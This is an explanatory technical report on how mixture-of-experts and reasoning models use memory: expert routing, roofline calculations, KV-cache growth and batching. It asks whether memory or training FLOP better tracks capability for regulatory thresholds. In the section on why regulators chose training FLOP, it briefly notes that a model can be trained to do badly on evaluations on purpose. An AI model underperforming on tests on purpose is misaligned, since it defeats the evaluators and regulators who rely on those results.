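# Memory demand of mixture-of-experts and reasoning models, and whether memory tracks AI capability better than training FLOP

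## What training FLOP, memory capacity and memory bandwidth measure

Training FLOP (floating-point operations) is the total number of arithmetic operations, mostly multiplications and additions, used to train an AI model. Regulators use it as a proxy for what a model can do. The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

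The research behind such thresholds dealt mostly with dense models, which use all their parameters for every piece of text they process. Two kinds of model that have since become common need more memory for each operation than those older dense models did. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model contains many sub-networks, or experts, and uses only a few at a time, but the computer must store them all. A reasoning model writes a long chain of intermediate text before it answers, and the record of that text also takes up memory. Memory might therefore be a better guide to capability than training FLOP. But it might instead measure how many people a company can serve at once with a model whose abilities training has already fixed.

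### Parameters, tokens and training

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Its parameters, also called weights, are the stored numbers it uses to predict the next token from the tokens so far. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, describe training as an iterative process in which a model adapts its parameters to a large amount of data. Inference is the use of the trained model.

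During inference a dense model performs about two operations per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. Training costs about six, because the computer must also work backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change. Hence a widely used rule of thumb:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) applies this estimate to Llama 3 70B, Meta's dense model with 70 billion parameters. Meta trained the model on about 15 trillion tokens, so the estimate comes to 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a little under the European threshold.

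### The three quantities on one chip

NVIDIA's specifications for the H100, a processor for AI data centres, list 80 gigabytes (GB) of memory, a memory bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second (TB/s), and 1,979 trillion operations per second in BF16, a number format that takes two bytes per value. The last figure assumes that two of every four weights are zero and that the chip skips them. Without this skipping, the speed is half as high, according to a footnote in an earlier data sheet from NVIDIA (2024), so an H100 performs about 989 trillion BF16 operations per second on ordinary weights.

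Memory capacity is the number of bytes a chip can hold at one time, which is 80 GB for an H100. It determines whether a model fits. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of Llama 3 70B take up 140 GB, so at least two H100s are needed for the weights alone. Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second that can travel between that memory and the arithmetic units, which is 3.35 TB/s for an H100. It determines how quickly the chip can use the data it holds.

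Memory here means high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Manufacturers stack several layers of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, connect them vertically, and mount the stack right beside the processor. This closeness allows far more parallel channels between the two than a memory module elsewhere on a circuit board could have. According to AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026), HBM accounts for half the production cost of an AI chip. Processors also have a little SRAM on the silicon itself. SRAM is extremely fast, but its density is low, according to SemiAnalysis' *Scaling the Memory Wall*, so a large model will not fit there. Most leading AI chips use HBM, and only three companies make it at a globally competitive scale, according to *High Bandwidth Memory* by Freed, Pilz and colleagues (2026).

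### The roofline model

Which of the two speeds holds a chip back, its arithmetic or its memory bandwidth? That depends on the work. The standard way to find out dates from 2008, when Williams, Waterman and Patterson, in *Roofline*, proposed a simple upper bound for the speed of a program:

attainable operations per second = the smaller of (peak operations per second) and (memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

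Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations a program performs for each byte it reads from memory. Williams and his co-authors preferred the term "operational intensity" to make clear that they counted traffic to main memory, not to on-chip caches. Plotted against arithmetic intensity, the bound on a program's speed looks like a roof that slopes upward while bandwidth is the limit and runs flat once arithmetic is. The corner where the two parts meet is called the ridge point. Programs to its left are memory-bound, so faster arithmetic would not help them, while programs to its right are compute-bound.

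The ridge point depends on the chip, not on the program it runs. For the H100 it is 989 trillion operations per second divided by 3.35 trillion bytes per second, or about 295 operations per byte. By comparison, a dual-core AMD Opteron in the 2008 paper had a ridge point of 1.0. Its four-core successor had about four times the arithmetic speed but the same memory channels, so its ridge point was 4.4 and a program with an intensity of 1 ran no faster on it.

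Language models fall on both sides of the ridge because inference has two phases. In prefill, the chip processes the user's whole prompt in parallel. In decode, it generates the answer one token at a time, and each new token requires another pass over the weights. Llama 3 8B, a dense model with 8 billion parameters, has 16 GB of weights, which fit on one H100. To generate one token for one user, the chip must read all 16 GB, which takes about 4.8 milliseconds at full bandwidth. It also performs 16 billion operations, an intensity of one operation per byte. These take about 0.016 milliseconds, so the arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time. In prefill, a 1,000-token prompt also requires reading the weights only once, in 4.8 milliseconds, but its 16 trillion operations take about 16 milliseconds, so arithmetic speed is the limit.

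Operators can raise the intensity of decode by batching, which means generating tokens for many users in the same step so that one reading of the weights serves them all. In *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, Singh (2026) calculates that an H100 needs a batch of about 295 before the weights stop being the bottleneck. Batching does not reduce traffic from the KV cache, the stored record of earlier tokens that the model reads again for every new one, because each conversation has its own cache.

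All these figures are upper limits that real software doesn't reach. They still show that a chip's rating in operations per second can be a poor guide to how many tokens it will produce. Sustained bandwidth determines the achievable rate in the decode phase, as Patel and Singh write in their review.

### Totals, stocks and rates

Training FLOP is the total number of operations performed during a training run, so it depends on time as much as on hardware. Heim and Koessler give the example of one A100, the H100's predecessor, which performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations if it runs at full speed for a week. Over two weeks, the total doubles. Memory capacity is the amount of memory a cluster has at a given moment, and running the cluster for longer doesn't increase it. The table applies this distinction to the European threshold, on the generous assumption that every H100 runs at its peak speed throughout.

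| H100s in the cluster | Time to reach 10²⁵ operations | HBM in the cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 320 years | 80 GB |
| 1,000 | 117 days | 80 TB |
| 10,000 | 12 days | 800 TB |

All three rows reach the same training FLOP, but their memory capacities differ by a factor of 10,000. The first row is unrealistic because the run would take centuries. It would take even longer for a large model, which a single chip could not hold in its HBM and would have to fetch in pieces from slower storage. This matters for regulation because a small cluster can reach any training FLOP total if it runs for long enough and has somewhere to store the model.

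A model's training FLOP count is fixed once the run ends, and copying or deploying the model does not change it. The memory used for the run becomes available for other work, so a company can use the same 80 TB to train one model in spring, train another in summer, and serve customers in autumn.

Bandwidth is a rate, and its natural counterpart is the chip's speed in operations per second. A memory figure strictly comparable to training FLOP would be the total number of bytes moved during a run, which the European threshold does not count. Comparisons between "compute" and "memory" often overlook this and compare a total (training FLOP) with a stock (memory capacity).

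### Why regulators chose training FLOP

Regulators want to know how capable a model is, preferably before its release. Direct tests can only be run once the model exists, and they are hard to do well. Small changes in the wording of a prompt can shift the results, a developer can train a model to do badly on purpose, and it is hard to prove that a model lacks an ability. A capability proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what a model can do, avoids some of these problems.

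Heim and Koessler's case for training FLOP begins with scaling laws, the empirical finding that a model's prediction error (its loss) falls predictably as training FLOP grows. Lower loss tends to go with better performance on practical tasks, and more capable models can do more damage. Heim and Koessler concede that the links from training FLOP to loss, from loss to capability and from capability to risk are all imperfect. Much of their argument is practical. A developer can estimate training FLOP before training starts, and an outside party such as a cloud provider can check it without seeing the model's design. Training FLOP rises with cost, so a high threshold spares small firms. A developer who cuts training FLOP to stay below a threshold will generally get a weaker model if it uses the same methods.

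European lawmakers similarly described cumulative training computation as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" in the European Commission's *Recital 111*, part of the explanatory text of the EU's AI Act. *Recital 112*, the next passage, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, gives a practical reason for using this measure. Developers have to plan training and allocate computing resources in advance, so they can know early that a model will cross the threshold. The Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* sets out two ways to calculate training compute, one from the hardware and how long it ran, and the other from the parameters, as in the rule of thumb above. The Commission's 2025 guidelines call training compute an "imperfect proxy", according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published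 ahead of 2 August deadline*.

Heim and Koessler do not include memory among the eleven metrics they compare. The closest metric is the number of parameters, which largely determines how many bytes a model occupies. They rate its correlation with risk "low to medium", against "medium" for training FLOP, partly because an MoE design can raise the parameter count considerably without necessarily making the model more capable. This is only weak evidence against memory, because they present the ranking as a first pass and base it on judgement rather than new measurements.

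Their paper also dates from May 2024, before reasoning models became common. At that time, fine-tuning and other training after the main run usually added around 1% to a model's total training FLOP. The largest addition they knew of, apart from one small robotics model, was about 14%. They therefore advised regulators to leave this later training out of the count, although Recital 111 includes it. They warned that training FLOP would become a worse proxy if the main run came to matter less for a model's final abilities.

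### Three levels of the question

"Does memory track capability?" can mean at least three things, and the answer need not be the same for each.

The question of whether memory tracks capability better than training FLOP can be asked about individual models. Memory then means a model's footprint, the bytes its weights and caches occupy while it runs. The question is whether comparing two models' footprints would identify the more capable one more often than comparing their training FLOP.

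Whether memory tracks capability better than training FLOP can be a question about one training run. A developer's cluster has a fixed arithmetic speed, memory capacity and memory bandwidth. The question is then which of these limits the resulting model, and whether more memory would have allowed a better one.

The question can also be about the hardware stock of a company or a country. Heim and Koessler distinguish thresholds on a training run from thresholds on possession of computing infrastructure, which its owner can also use to deploy models. At this level analysts add up chips or HBM stacks. One guess, from an AI Frontiers article, is that Chinese manufacturers could produce about 7 million units of HBM in 2026, which the article converts into some 600,000 chips with the performance of an H100. A country that doubles such a stock can run twice as many copies of the same model. It is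 much less clear that it can also build a better model, and much of the disagreement about memory comes from conflating the two.

### What a good proxy must do

A proxy for capability should at least rank models correctly, so that the model with the higher number is usually the more capable one. Memory footprint can fail to distinguish even a simple pair, such as Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B, which both have 140 GB of weights. Meta trained the first on 2 trillion tokens and the second on 15 trillion, so by Patel and Singh's estimates the second took about 7.5 times as much training FLOP.

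A proxy should also keep ranking models correctly when designs change, which is a harder requirement. As long as everyone builds dense models and increases data in proportion to parameters, training FLOP grows with the square of the parameter count. A model with ten times the parameters then takes a hundred times the operations to train. Training FLOP and memory therefore rank models in the same order, so evidence from such a period cannot show which is the better proxy.

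New model designs make these measures diverge, and each has its own weaknesses. Better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with less training FLOP. Developers can also raise or lower the number of bytes a model takes up. MoE designs raise the number. Mixtral 8×7B, for example, stores 46.7 billion parameters but uses only 12.9 billion for any one token. Quantization, or storing each weight with fewer bits, lowers it. Patel and Singh cite a method that goes down to three or four bits per weight with minimal loss of accuracy. At four bits, Llama 3 70B would shrink from 140 GB to 35 GB, fit on a single H100 and remain nearly as capable.

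Developers with more money buy more arithmetic capacity and more memory, and they also hire better researchers and collect better data. Almost anything expensive will therefore correlate with capability across released models, so such a correlation cannot separate the effect of memory from that of training FLOP. An experiment can separate them by holding one fixed while varying the other.

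## Calculations: why sparse expert models need more memory per operation

A transformer, the design behind nearly all language models, is a stack of layers with two parts each. The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward network then processes each token on its own. An MoE model leaves the attention part unchanged but replaces the single feed-forward network in each layer with many, called experts. Each token passes through only a few experts, which is why engineers call these models sparse.

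### How an expert layer works

DeepSeek (2024), a Chinese AI company, describes one such design in its technical report on the model DeepSeek-V3. Inside this model a token is a vector, a list of 7,168 numbers that changes from layer to layer. An expert layer processes the vector in four steps:

1. The router, a small set of learned weights, holds one vector for each of the layer's 256 experts. It multiplies the token's vector with each of these, number by number, adds up the products and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1.
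2. The router keeps the eight experts with the highest scores. The other 248 do no work for this token.
3. It divides each of the eight scores by their total. The results are the gating values, which add up to 1.
4. Each of the eight experts processes the token's vector with its own weights. The layer multiplies each output by that expert's gating value and adds them up.

With k experts chosen out of E, the whole layer computes

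output = x + shared(x) + the sum over the k chosen experts of (gating value × expert(x))

where x is the incoming vector and "shared" is one further expert that V3 applies to every token. The active fraction is k/E, here 8/256 or about 3%. The next layer has its own router and its own 256 experts, so the choice starts afresh.

Training can go wrong if the router sends most tokens to a few experts. The others then learn little, and the chips that hold those few become a bottleneck. The usual remedy is a penalty for uneven routing, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek's engineers instead gave each expert a bias, a number used in step 2 but not in the gating values. After each training step, the software slightly lowers the bias of overloaded experts and raises that of underloaded ones.

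Nobody can know in advance which experts a token will need, because each router chooses only when the token reaches that router's layer. An operator who wants fast answers therefore has to keep all the experts in memory.

### Bytes held per operation

V3 has 61 layers, and all but the first three contain experts. Those layers hold 14,848 routed experts with about 44 million parameters each, or about 654 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters. The model uses 37 billion parameters for each token. About 20 billion of these belong to the chosen experts. The other 17 billion, mostly in attention and the shared experts, are used for every token.

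DeepSeek's engineers trained V3 largely with 8-bit numbers, so it is natural to count one byte per parameter. V3 then takes up 671 GB and performs about 74 billion operations per token, two for each active parameter. Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model from Meta, takes up 405 GB at the same precision and performs about 810 billion. V3 therefore holds about 9 bytes for each operation it performs on a token, while Llama holds 0.5, an 18-fold difference. Storing both models in fewer bits would shrink both figures and leave the factor of 18 unchanged, since it is simply V3's total parameters divided by its active ones. (These counts leave out the work of attending to earlier tokens, which grows with the length of the conversation.)

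Other MoE models lie between these two or beyond V3. The table uses parameter counts from *MoE-CAP* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for systems that run MoE models, with each parameter again taking one byte.

| Model | Experts used per token in each layer | Total parameters | Active parameters | Bytes held per operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | dense | 405 billion | 405 billion | 0.5 |
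| Mixtral 8×22B | 2 of 8 | 141 billion | 39 billion | 1.8 |
| Grok-1 | 2 of 8 | 314 billion | 77 billion | 2.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 8 of 128 | 235 billion | 22 billion | 5.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 8 of 256, plus 1 shared | 671 billion | 37 billion | 9.1 |
| Snowflake Arctic | 2 of 128 | 480 billion | 17 billion | 14.1 |

The gap is nearly the same in training. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek's engineers, gives a figure of 250 billion operations per token for training V3, against 2,448 billion for Llama 3.1 405B. Over V3's 14.8 trillion training tokens, that is 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations, a little over a third of the European threshold. A dense model with the same 671 billion parameters as V3 would occupy the same amount of memory, but training it on the same tokens would have needed about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, six times the threshold.

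In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 outperformed the other open models of its time, including Llama. V3 has 1.7 times Llama's memory footprint but used a tenth of the training FLOP per token, so the comparison favours memory as the measure of capability. However, this is only one pair of models, DeepSeek ran the tests itself, and Meta and DeepSeek used different training data.

Some of the weights can also be stored outside HBM. Jiang and colleagues tested software that keeps experts in ordinary server memory or on solid-state drives and fetches them when a token needs them. With a small Qwen3 model, this cut the purchase cost of the hardware by nearly 60% at the same accuracy, but each token took 0.15 seconds instead of 0.058. With the much larger Qwen3-235B, a system that kept the weights on the GPUs in 8-bit form generated over 75 times as many tokens per second as one that fetched experts from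 outside the GPUs. Fetching experts can still be fast enough for a single user. Zhao and colleagues report that the complete V3 runs at nearly 20 tokens per second on a server that costs about $10,000 and has one consumer graphics card. A count of HBM would largely miss such a machine, though the machine could not serve many people.

### How a batch breaks up

The memory bandwidth a model needs depends on how many bytes the chips must read at each step, which for an MoE model changes with the number of users.

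With one user, the chips read only the experts that the routers choose. V3 reads about 37 GB of its 671 GB of weights per token and performs two operations for each byte, the same as a dense model with 8-bit weights. Its arithmetic intensity is no worse than Llama's, and it reads far fewer bytes and performs far fewer operations per token.

With many users, the tokens in a batch scatter over the experts. According to *Efficient CPU-GPU collaborative MoE inference via Adaptive Expert Assignment* (2026), a batch of B tokens produces B × k pairs of token and expert in every MoE layer. Each expert therefore processes Bk/E tokens on average. The share of experts that at least one token needs follows from a formula in *Inference economics of language models* (2025), on the assumption that routing is random and even:

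share of experts read = 1 − (1 − k/E)^B

For V3 this gives 3% with one token, 22% with 8 tokens, 64% with 32 and 98% with 128. At 128 tokens the chips read nearly the whole model at every step, but each expert processes only four tokens on average. A dense layer would apply each weight it reads to all 128.

This raises the batch size an operator needs to keep the chips busy. An expert needs about 295 tokens to reach the ridge point of an H100, the same as a dense layer, but it receives only one token in 32, so V3 needs a batch of about 9,400. In *MegaScale-Infer*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) analyze a less sparse model, Mixtral 8×22B, on A100 chips, where a dense layer needs 156 tokens. Mixtral sends each token to two of its eight experts, so a batch of 156 gives each expert 39 tokens, and the expert layers can use at most 25% of the chips' arithmetic speed.

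The required batch equals the chip's ridge point multiplied by E/k, whether the service runs on 16 chips or 300. Switching to 8-bit numbers does not lower it. *Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks* (2025) explains that the switch halves the bytes, but NVIDIA's chips also compute twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so the two effects cancel.

In practice, routing is uneven and chips need larger batches than the roofline model implies. In measurements from *Making MoE-based LLM Inference Resilient with Tarragon* (2026), most experts of a Qwen3 model received fewer than 200 tokens from a batch of 821, while the A100 chips needed roughly 256 to 512 per expert to work efficiently.

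### Busy services and small ones

Suppose an operator runs each model on 16 H100s with 8-bit weights. Sixteen is a practical minimum for V3, since a standard server with eight H100s has 640 GB of memory, too little for the model's weights. The table shows how long one decode step would take if the chips ran at their peak speeds. It counts only the weights, not caches or network delays.

| Tokens in the batch | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B |
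|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 ms | 7.6 ms |
| 100 | 12 ms | 7.6 ms |
| 10,000 | 23 ms | 256 ms |

For a single user V3 is eleven times faster. With 100 users it is slower than Llama, although it performs less than a tenth of the operations, and its arithmetic units are busy only 2% of the time. With 10,000 it is eleven times faster again, because by then both models are compute-bound. (Sixteen chips would not have room for 10,000 long conversations. An operator with that many users would add chips, which would shorten the times for both models alike.)

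Network delays narrow the gap for a single user. The fuller calculation in *Inference economics of language models* includes them and assumes that a small model drafts tokens for the large one to check. It gives V3 a top speed of 215 tokens per second on 14 H100s, less than twice the 122 it gives Llama 3.1 405B on 48.

A busy service can therefore avoid the bandwidth limit if its batches are large enough. Operators use expert parallelism to build such batches. They place different experts on different chips, and each chip receives the tokens for its experts from the whole cluster. Each chip then stores fewer weights, which leaves more memory for the caches of ongoing conversations.

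*Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks* simulates this for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with V3's architecture, on 32 of NVIDIA's newer B200 chips. The cluster can hold 7,360 conversations of 8,192 tokens at once, because V3's design compresses the KV cache. The B200's ridge point requires about 9,000, and 8-bit weights free enough memory to reach that number. The paper concludes that batching can make MoE layers as efficient as dense ones. For Llama 4 Maverick, which uses one of 128 experts per token and has a larger cache, the same cluster runs out of memory at 3,328 conversations, far fewer than it would need. The simulator's results agreed with tests on H100s within a single server, but nobody ran the 32-chip system.

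Zhu and colleagues, most of them at ByteDance, put attention and experts on separate chips, so that many copies of the attention part could send their tokens to one set of experts. On models of 132 to 317 billion parameters, they measured up to 1.9 times as many tokens per second per GPU as with existing software.

Spreading experts across chips adds network traffic, because every token's vector has to travel to the chips that hold its experts and back at every layer. Zhao and colleagues calculate that with one expert per chip, 32 tokens at a time and a common type of network, this traffic alone limits V3 to 67 tokens per second for each user. With the much faster links inside NVIDIA's 72-chip racks, the theoretical limit would be about 1,200. Memory access can still be the bottleneck even when experts are spread out, as in DeepSeek's own deployment on 320 chips, where each expert usually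 processes at most 256 tokens at a time.

None of this reduces the need for capacity. Spreading the experts over more chips leaves the total at 671 GB, and an operator who runs several copies of V3 needs that much memory for each. In simulations from *Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks*, one group of 256 chips processed long conversations faster than eight groups of 32, because it stored the experts once instead of eight times and used the freed memory for caches.

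Capacity may matter less than this suggests. An H100 takes about 24 milliseconds to read its full 80 GB, so a service that gives each user more than about 41 tokens per second cannot read the whole memory for every token. Beyond that speed, according to *Inference economics of language models*, more capacity would not improve the trade-off between cost and speed. This applies only to fast services whose model already fits in memory. Slower, cheaper services can still fill all their memory, and the weights of V3 need at least nine H100s at any speed.

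### The qs inequality

An MoE model might still be the better bargain if it is good enough for its size. The fair comparison is with a dense model of equal quality, and Adhinarayanan and Jayasena (2026), in *The qs Inequality*, set out to make it. Both work at the chip maker AMD. Their argument uses two numbers:

- s is the active fraction, k/E.
- q is the factor by which a dense model must exceed the MoE model's active parameters to be equally good.

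Let W be the size of all the experts together. For one token the model uses sW of it, so the equally good dense model has size qsW. In a large batch of B tokens, the chips read all the experts once, which makes W/B bytes per token. For the dense model they read qsW/B. Dividing the first by the second gives

weight traffic of the MoE model ÷ weight traffic of the dense model = 1/(qs)

When qs is below 1, the equally good dense model is smaller than the whole MoE model, so the MoE model moves more bytes of weights per token. For V3, Adhinarayanan and Jayasena set s at 1/32 and q at 5. This makes qs about 0.16, so V3 moves 6.4 times as many bytes as the dense model.

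Resident experts also take up HBM that could otherwise hold KV caches, so the MoE model must use smaller batches. This effect is modest. On 64 chips, V3 has room for 244 conversations of 128,000 tokens, and the dense model has room for 267. On 32 chips, the figures are 100 and 130.

Adhinarayanan and Jayasena then calculate decode throughput for V3 and its dense equal on 64 chips with 180 GB of memory each:

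| Context length in tokens | Advantage of the dense model |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.1 times |
| 16,000 | 5.3 times |
| 128,000 | 4.5 times |
| 1 million | 4.2 times |
| 16 million | none |

The dense model's advantage is 4.4 times for Qwen3-235B at 128,000 tokens and 1.6 times for Grok-1, which uses two of its eight experts. The paper concludes that MoE is best seen as a way to save on training, and suggests distilling the finished model, which means training a dense model to imitate it.

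### How far the inequality holds

The direction of the inequality is hard to dispute for V3, because it would fail only if V3 were as good as a dense model with 671 billion parameters, 18 times its active parameter count. The size of the dense advantage is less certain, because every throughput figure comes from a cost model. Adhinarayanan and Jayasena did not run either kind of model on real chips.

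The calculation depends heavily on q, which comes from two pairs of small models in a 2022 paper on a system called DeepSpeed-MoE. With 1.3 billion active parameters, the MoE version reached a loss of 2.12 and the dense version 2.34. With 350 million, the losses were 2.29 and 2.60. An older scaling law, in which loss falls with the 0.076th power of the parameter count, converts these differences into model sizes. The conversion raises the ratio of the losses to the power of 13, so a 1% change in the ratio shifts q by about 14%. The results are 3.7 for the larger pair and 5.3 for the smaller one. V3 has 28 times as many active parameters as the larger of these models, and it has finer experts and a different router. The value of 5 may still be about right for V3, but two pairs of small models are weak evidence for it.

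Their dense stand-in for V3 is also too small. They take 1/32 of V3's 671 billion parameters, or 21 billion, as active and multiply by 5 to get 105 billion. But attention and the shared experts process every token, so V3's published active count is 37 billion. Since the DeepSpeed comparison matched models by total active parameters, the dense equivalent at q = 5 should have 185 billion parameters. V3 would then move 3.6 times as many bytes of weights as the dense model, not 6.4 times. If V3 instead matches Llama 3.1 405B, the factor falls to 1.7, and the dense model performs eleven times as many operations as V3.

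The advantage of 4.5 times at 128,000 tokens also does not follow from the weights and batch sizes alone. At this length, V3 reads about 9.2 GB of KV cache per new token, based on the 70 kilobytes per stored token that Zhao and colleagues give. If the cluster reads each weight once per step, the weights add 2.8 GB per token for V3 and 0.4 GB for the dense model. With the same cache reading for both, the totals are 12 GB and 9.6 GB, a difference of 25%. In the cost model, however, V3 spends six times as long on memory access as the dense model does. The cost model must therefore include far more weight traffic than this, or far less cache traffic.

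The dense model's advantage at short contexts comes from V3's communication between chips, not from memory. At 1,000 tokens of context, V3 needs roughly 20 units of time per token, and 17 of them go to sending tokens between chips. Without that delay it would need 3 units, against 10 for the dense model, making V3 about three times as fast. Operators can hide much of the delay by splitting the batch in two and computing on one half while sending the other, as Zhao and colleagues say DeepSeek does in its own service. The cost model allows for some overlap, but it spreads the experts over at most eight groups of chips, where V3's developers used 320. According to *Inference economics of language models*, spreading the experts widely adds little traffic because each token goes to at most k experts, regardless of the number of chips.

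The inequality also fails to predict one of the paper's results. For Grok-1 at q = 5, qs is 1.25, so the MoE model should move fewer bytes of weights than its dense equivalent. Yet the dense model is still 1.6 times faster in the cost model. Adhinarayanan and Jayasena respond that q is probably lower for models with few, large experts, and at q = 2 the dense advantage grows to 2.3 times. That may be true, but it means choosing q to suit the model without measuring q.

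They concede that MoE does better when batches shrink to about one, but they expect this only at contexts of tens of millions of tokens, because they always assume the cluster holds as many conversations as it can fit. A batch can also be small because few people are using the model, as on the $10,000 server.

Their result concerns the cost of serving a model, and they call training FLOP efficiency a poor proxy for "inference-time economics". But their factor q also bears on capability. If q is 5 for V3, a dense model with 185 billion parameters would be equally capable. V3 would have 3.6 times that model's memory footprint but use only a fifth of its training FLOP on the same data. Neither measure would rate the two models as equal, and which one comes closer depends on q, which nobody has measured at this scale.

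## Calculations: how long contexts and reasoning fill memory

A model's weights take up the same amount of memory however many people use it, but the KV cache grows with every open session and every token in it. MoE designs don't change the size of the cache, because it belongs to the attention part of each layer. Mixtral 8×7B has 46.7 billion parameters, but Patel and Singh calculate that its cache is exactly as large as that of Mistral 7B, a dense model with 7.3 billion.

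### What the cache holds

An attention layer turns each token's vector into a query, a key and a value, which are themselves lists of numbers. It processes a new token in three steps:

1. It multiplies the new token's query with the key of each earlier token, number by number, and adds up the products. This gives one score per earlier token.
2. It converts the scores into shares that add up to 1, with high scores getting most of the total.
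3. It multiplies each earlier token's value by that token's share and adds up the results.

A layer does this many times in parallel with different queries, keys and values, and each of these parallel units is a head.

Later tokens never need an earlier token's query, but they all need its key and value. These never change, because a token's vector does not depend on anything that comes after it. The software therefore stores them. Otherwise it would have to run the whole conversation through the model again for every new token. The size of the store follows from the model's dimensions:

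cache size = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × tokens × bytes per number

The 2 stands for one key and one value. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers with 8 key-value heads each, each key or value has 128 numbers, and each number takes two bytes. A single token therefore takes 516,096 bytes, or about half a megabyte.

The same model has 128 query heads per layer and uses grouped-query attention, with 16 query heads sharing each key-value head. If every query head had its own keys and values, as in the original transformer, one token would take up 8.3 megabytes. Meta's smaller models show how much sharing saves. For a context of 131,072 tokens, Patel and Singh calculate a cache of 68.7 GB for Llama 2 7B, which doesn't share key-value heads. (Llama 2 could not handle a text that long.) Llama 3 8B is newer, more capable and slightly larger, but its cache would be a quarter the size,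 17.2 GB, because four query heads share each key-value head.

### When the cache outgrows the weights

Zhao and colleagues list the cache size per token for three models, at two bytes per number. The table extends their figures to a session of 131,072 tokens, a common maximum that developers write as 128K, and again uses one byte per parameter for the weights.

| Model | Cache per token | Cache of one full session | Weights | Full sessions at which caches equal weights |
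|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 70,272 bytes | 9.2 GB | 671 GB | 73 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 327,680 bytes | 43 GB | 72 GB | 1.7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 516,096 bytes | 68 GB | 405 GB | 6 |

An operator who also stored the cache in 8-bit numbers could open twice as many sessions before reaching this point. The point depends only on the total number of cached tokens, which for V3 is about 9.5 million, enough for 73 sessions of full length or 2,300 sessions of 4,096 tokens.

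Singh works out the same crossover for Llama 3 70B with 16-bit weights and caches. A single session would need 427,000 tokens before its cache equalled the weights. With 32 simultaneous sessions, the crossover comes at 13,400 tokens each, and with 256, it comes at 1,700, or a few pages of text. On a busy service, a dense model's cache is therefore often larger than its weights.

Which model needs more total memory depends on the number of open sessions. V3 has 1.7 times the weights of Llama 3.1 405B but uses about a seventh of the cache per token. V3 therefore needs more memory with up to four full sessions, and Llama needs more with five or more. Since the number of open sessions doesn't affect what either model can do, a comparison of capability by memory would at least have to count weights and cache separately.

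### What a long chain of reasoning adds

If a user sends a 1,000-token prompt and gets a 500-token answer, the cache holds 1,500 tokens at the end. If a reasoning model writes 30,000 intermediate tokens before the same answer, the cache holds 31,500. The next table shows how many such sessions fit on 16 H100s alongside 8-bit weights, assuming that all sessions are at full length and nothing else takes up memory. The figures for V3 also apply to DeepSeek-R1. Llama 3.1 405B is not a reasoning model, but a reasoning model with its architecture would need the same amount of memory.

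| Architecture | Cache without reasoning | Cache with reasoning | Sessions without reasoning | Sessions with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.11 GB | 2.2 GB | 5,800 | 275 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.77 GB | 16 GB | 1,130 | 53 |

In practice, sessions start at different times, so the average cache is smaller and more caches fit in memory. But a reasoning session also lasts much longer, because the model generates 61 times as many tokens and rereads the growing cache for each one. In total, it reads 0.6 million cached tokens in the short session and 496 million in the long one, about 800 times as many, while the operations performed with the weights grow only 61-fold. For long answers, cache traffic grows roughly with the square of the length.

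Reasoning also makes the expert layers less efficient. V3 needs a batch of about 9,400 tokens to keep an H100's arithmetic units busy. With 275 sessions, each expert processes about nine tokens per step, but the chips still read nearly all the weights.

Context lengths in real services are less certain. Singh writes that reasoning pushes them from around 1,000 tokens toward 100,000 or even a million, but he gives this as a general observation, without data from a service. Contexts also grow because of agents, programs in which a model works on a task over many steps. Every tool an agent uses returns text, which enters the context as input. In its technical report *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek attributes the growing demand mainly to agents.

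Operators can fit more sessions into the same memory without changing the model's output. Early serving software reserved space for the longest possible answer, which wasted 60 to 80% of the cache memory, according to figures Singh cites. Current software allocates small blocks as a session grows, which cuts the waste to below 4%. When sessions begin with the same text, such as the standing instructions that many services put before every prompt, the software can also store that shared part once for all of them.

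The cache of an idle session can be moved out of HBM. DeepSeek keeps most of this cache on solid-state drives for at least 72 hours, so that a user or an agent can resume without prefilling the whole conversation again. Moving V3's 9.2 GB cache from server memory to a chip over a standard connection of 64 GB per second takes about 0.14 seconds. That delay is acceptable once per visit, but repeating the transfer for every token would limit a single user to about seven tokens per second. An active session's cache therefore has to be in HBM, but a count of HBM does not include the caches of paused sessions.

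### Why larger batches do not help

Batching does not reduce cache traffic, because each session has its own cache. Ordinary attention also does little arithmetic per byte read. In an example with one head and one earlier token, the key and the value each contain 128 numbers. Computing the score takes 128 multiplications and 128 additions, and adding the value to the weighted sum takes the same number, for a total of 512 operations. The chip reads 256 numbers at two bytes each, or 512 bytes, so the arithmetic intensity is one operation per byte.

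With grouped-query attention, the chip reads each key and value once for several query heads, so the intensity rises to 8 in Llama 3 70B and 16 in Llama 3.1 405B, still far below the H100's ridge point of 295. A larger batch doesn't raise this intensity, because twice as many sessions require twice the operations and twice the bytes. Including the weights, Singh derives that the intensity of decode for Llama 3 70B at 128,000 tokens cannot exceed 11.3 at any batch size.

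On 16 H100s, reading the 8-bit weights of Llama 3.1 405B takes 7.6 milliseconds per step. Reading the cache adds 1.3 milliseconds for each session with a full context, so six such sessions double the time per step.

### The exception: latent attention

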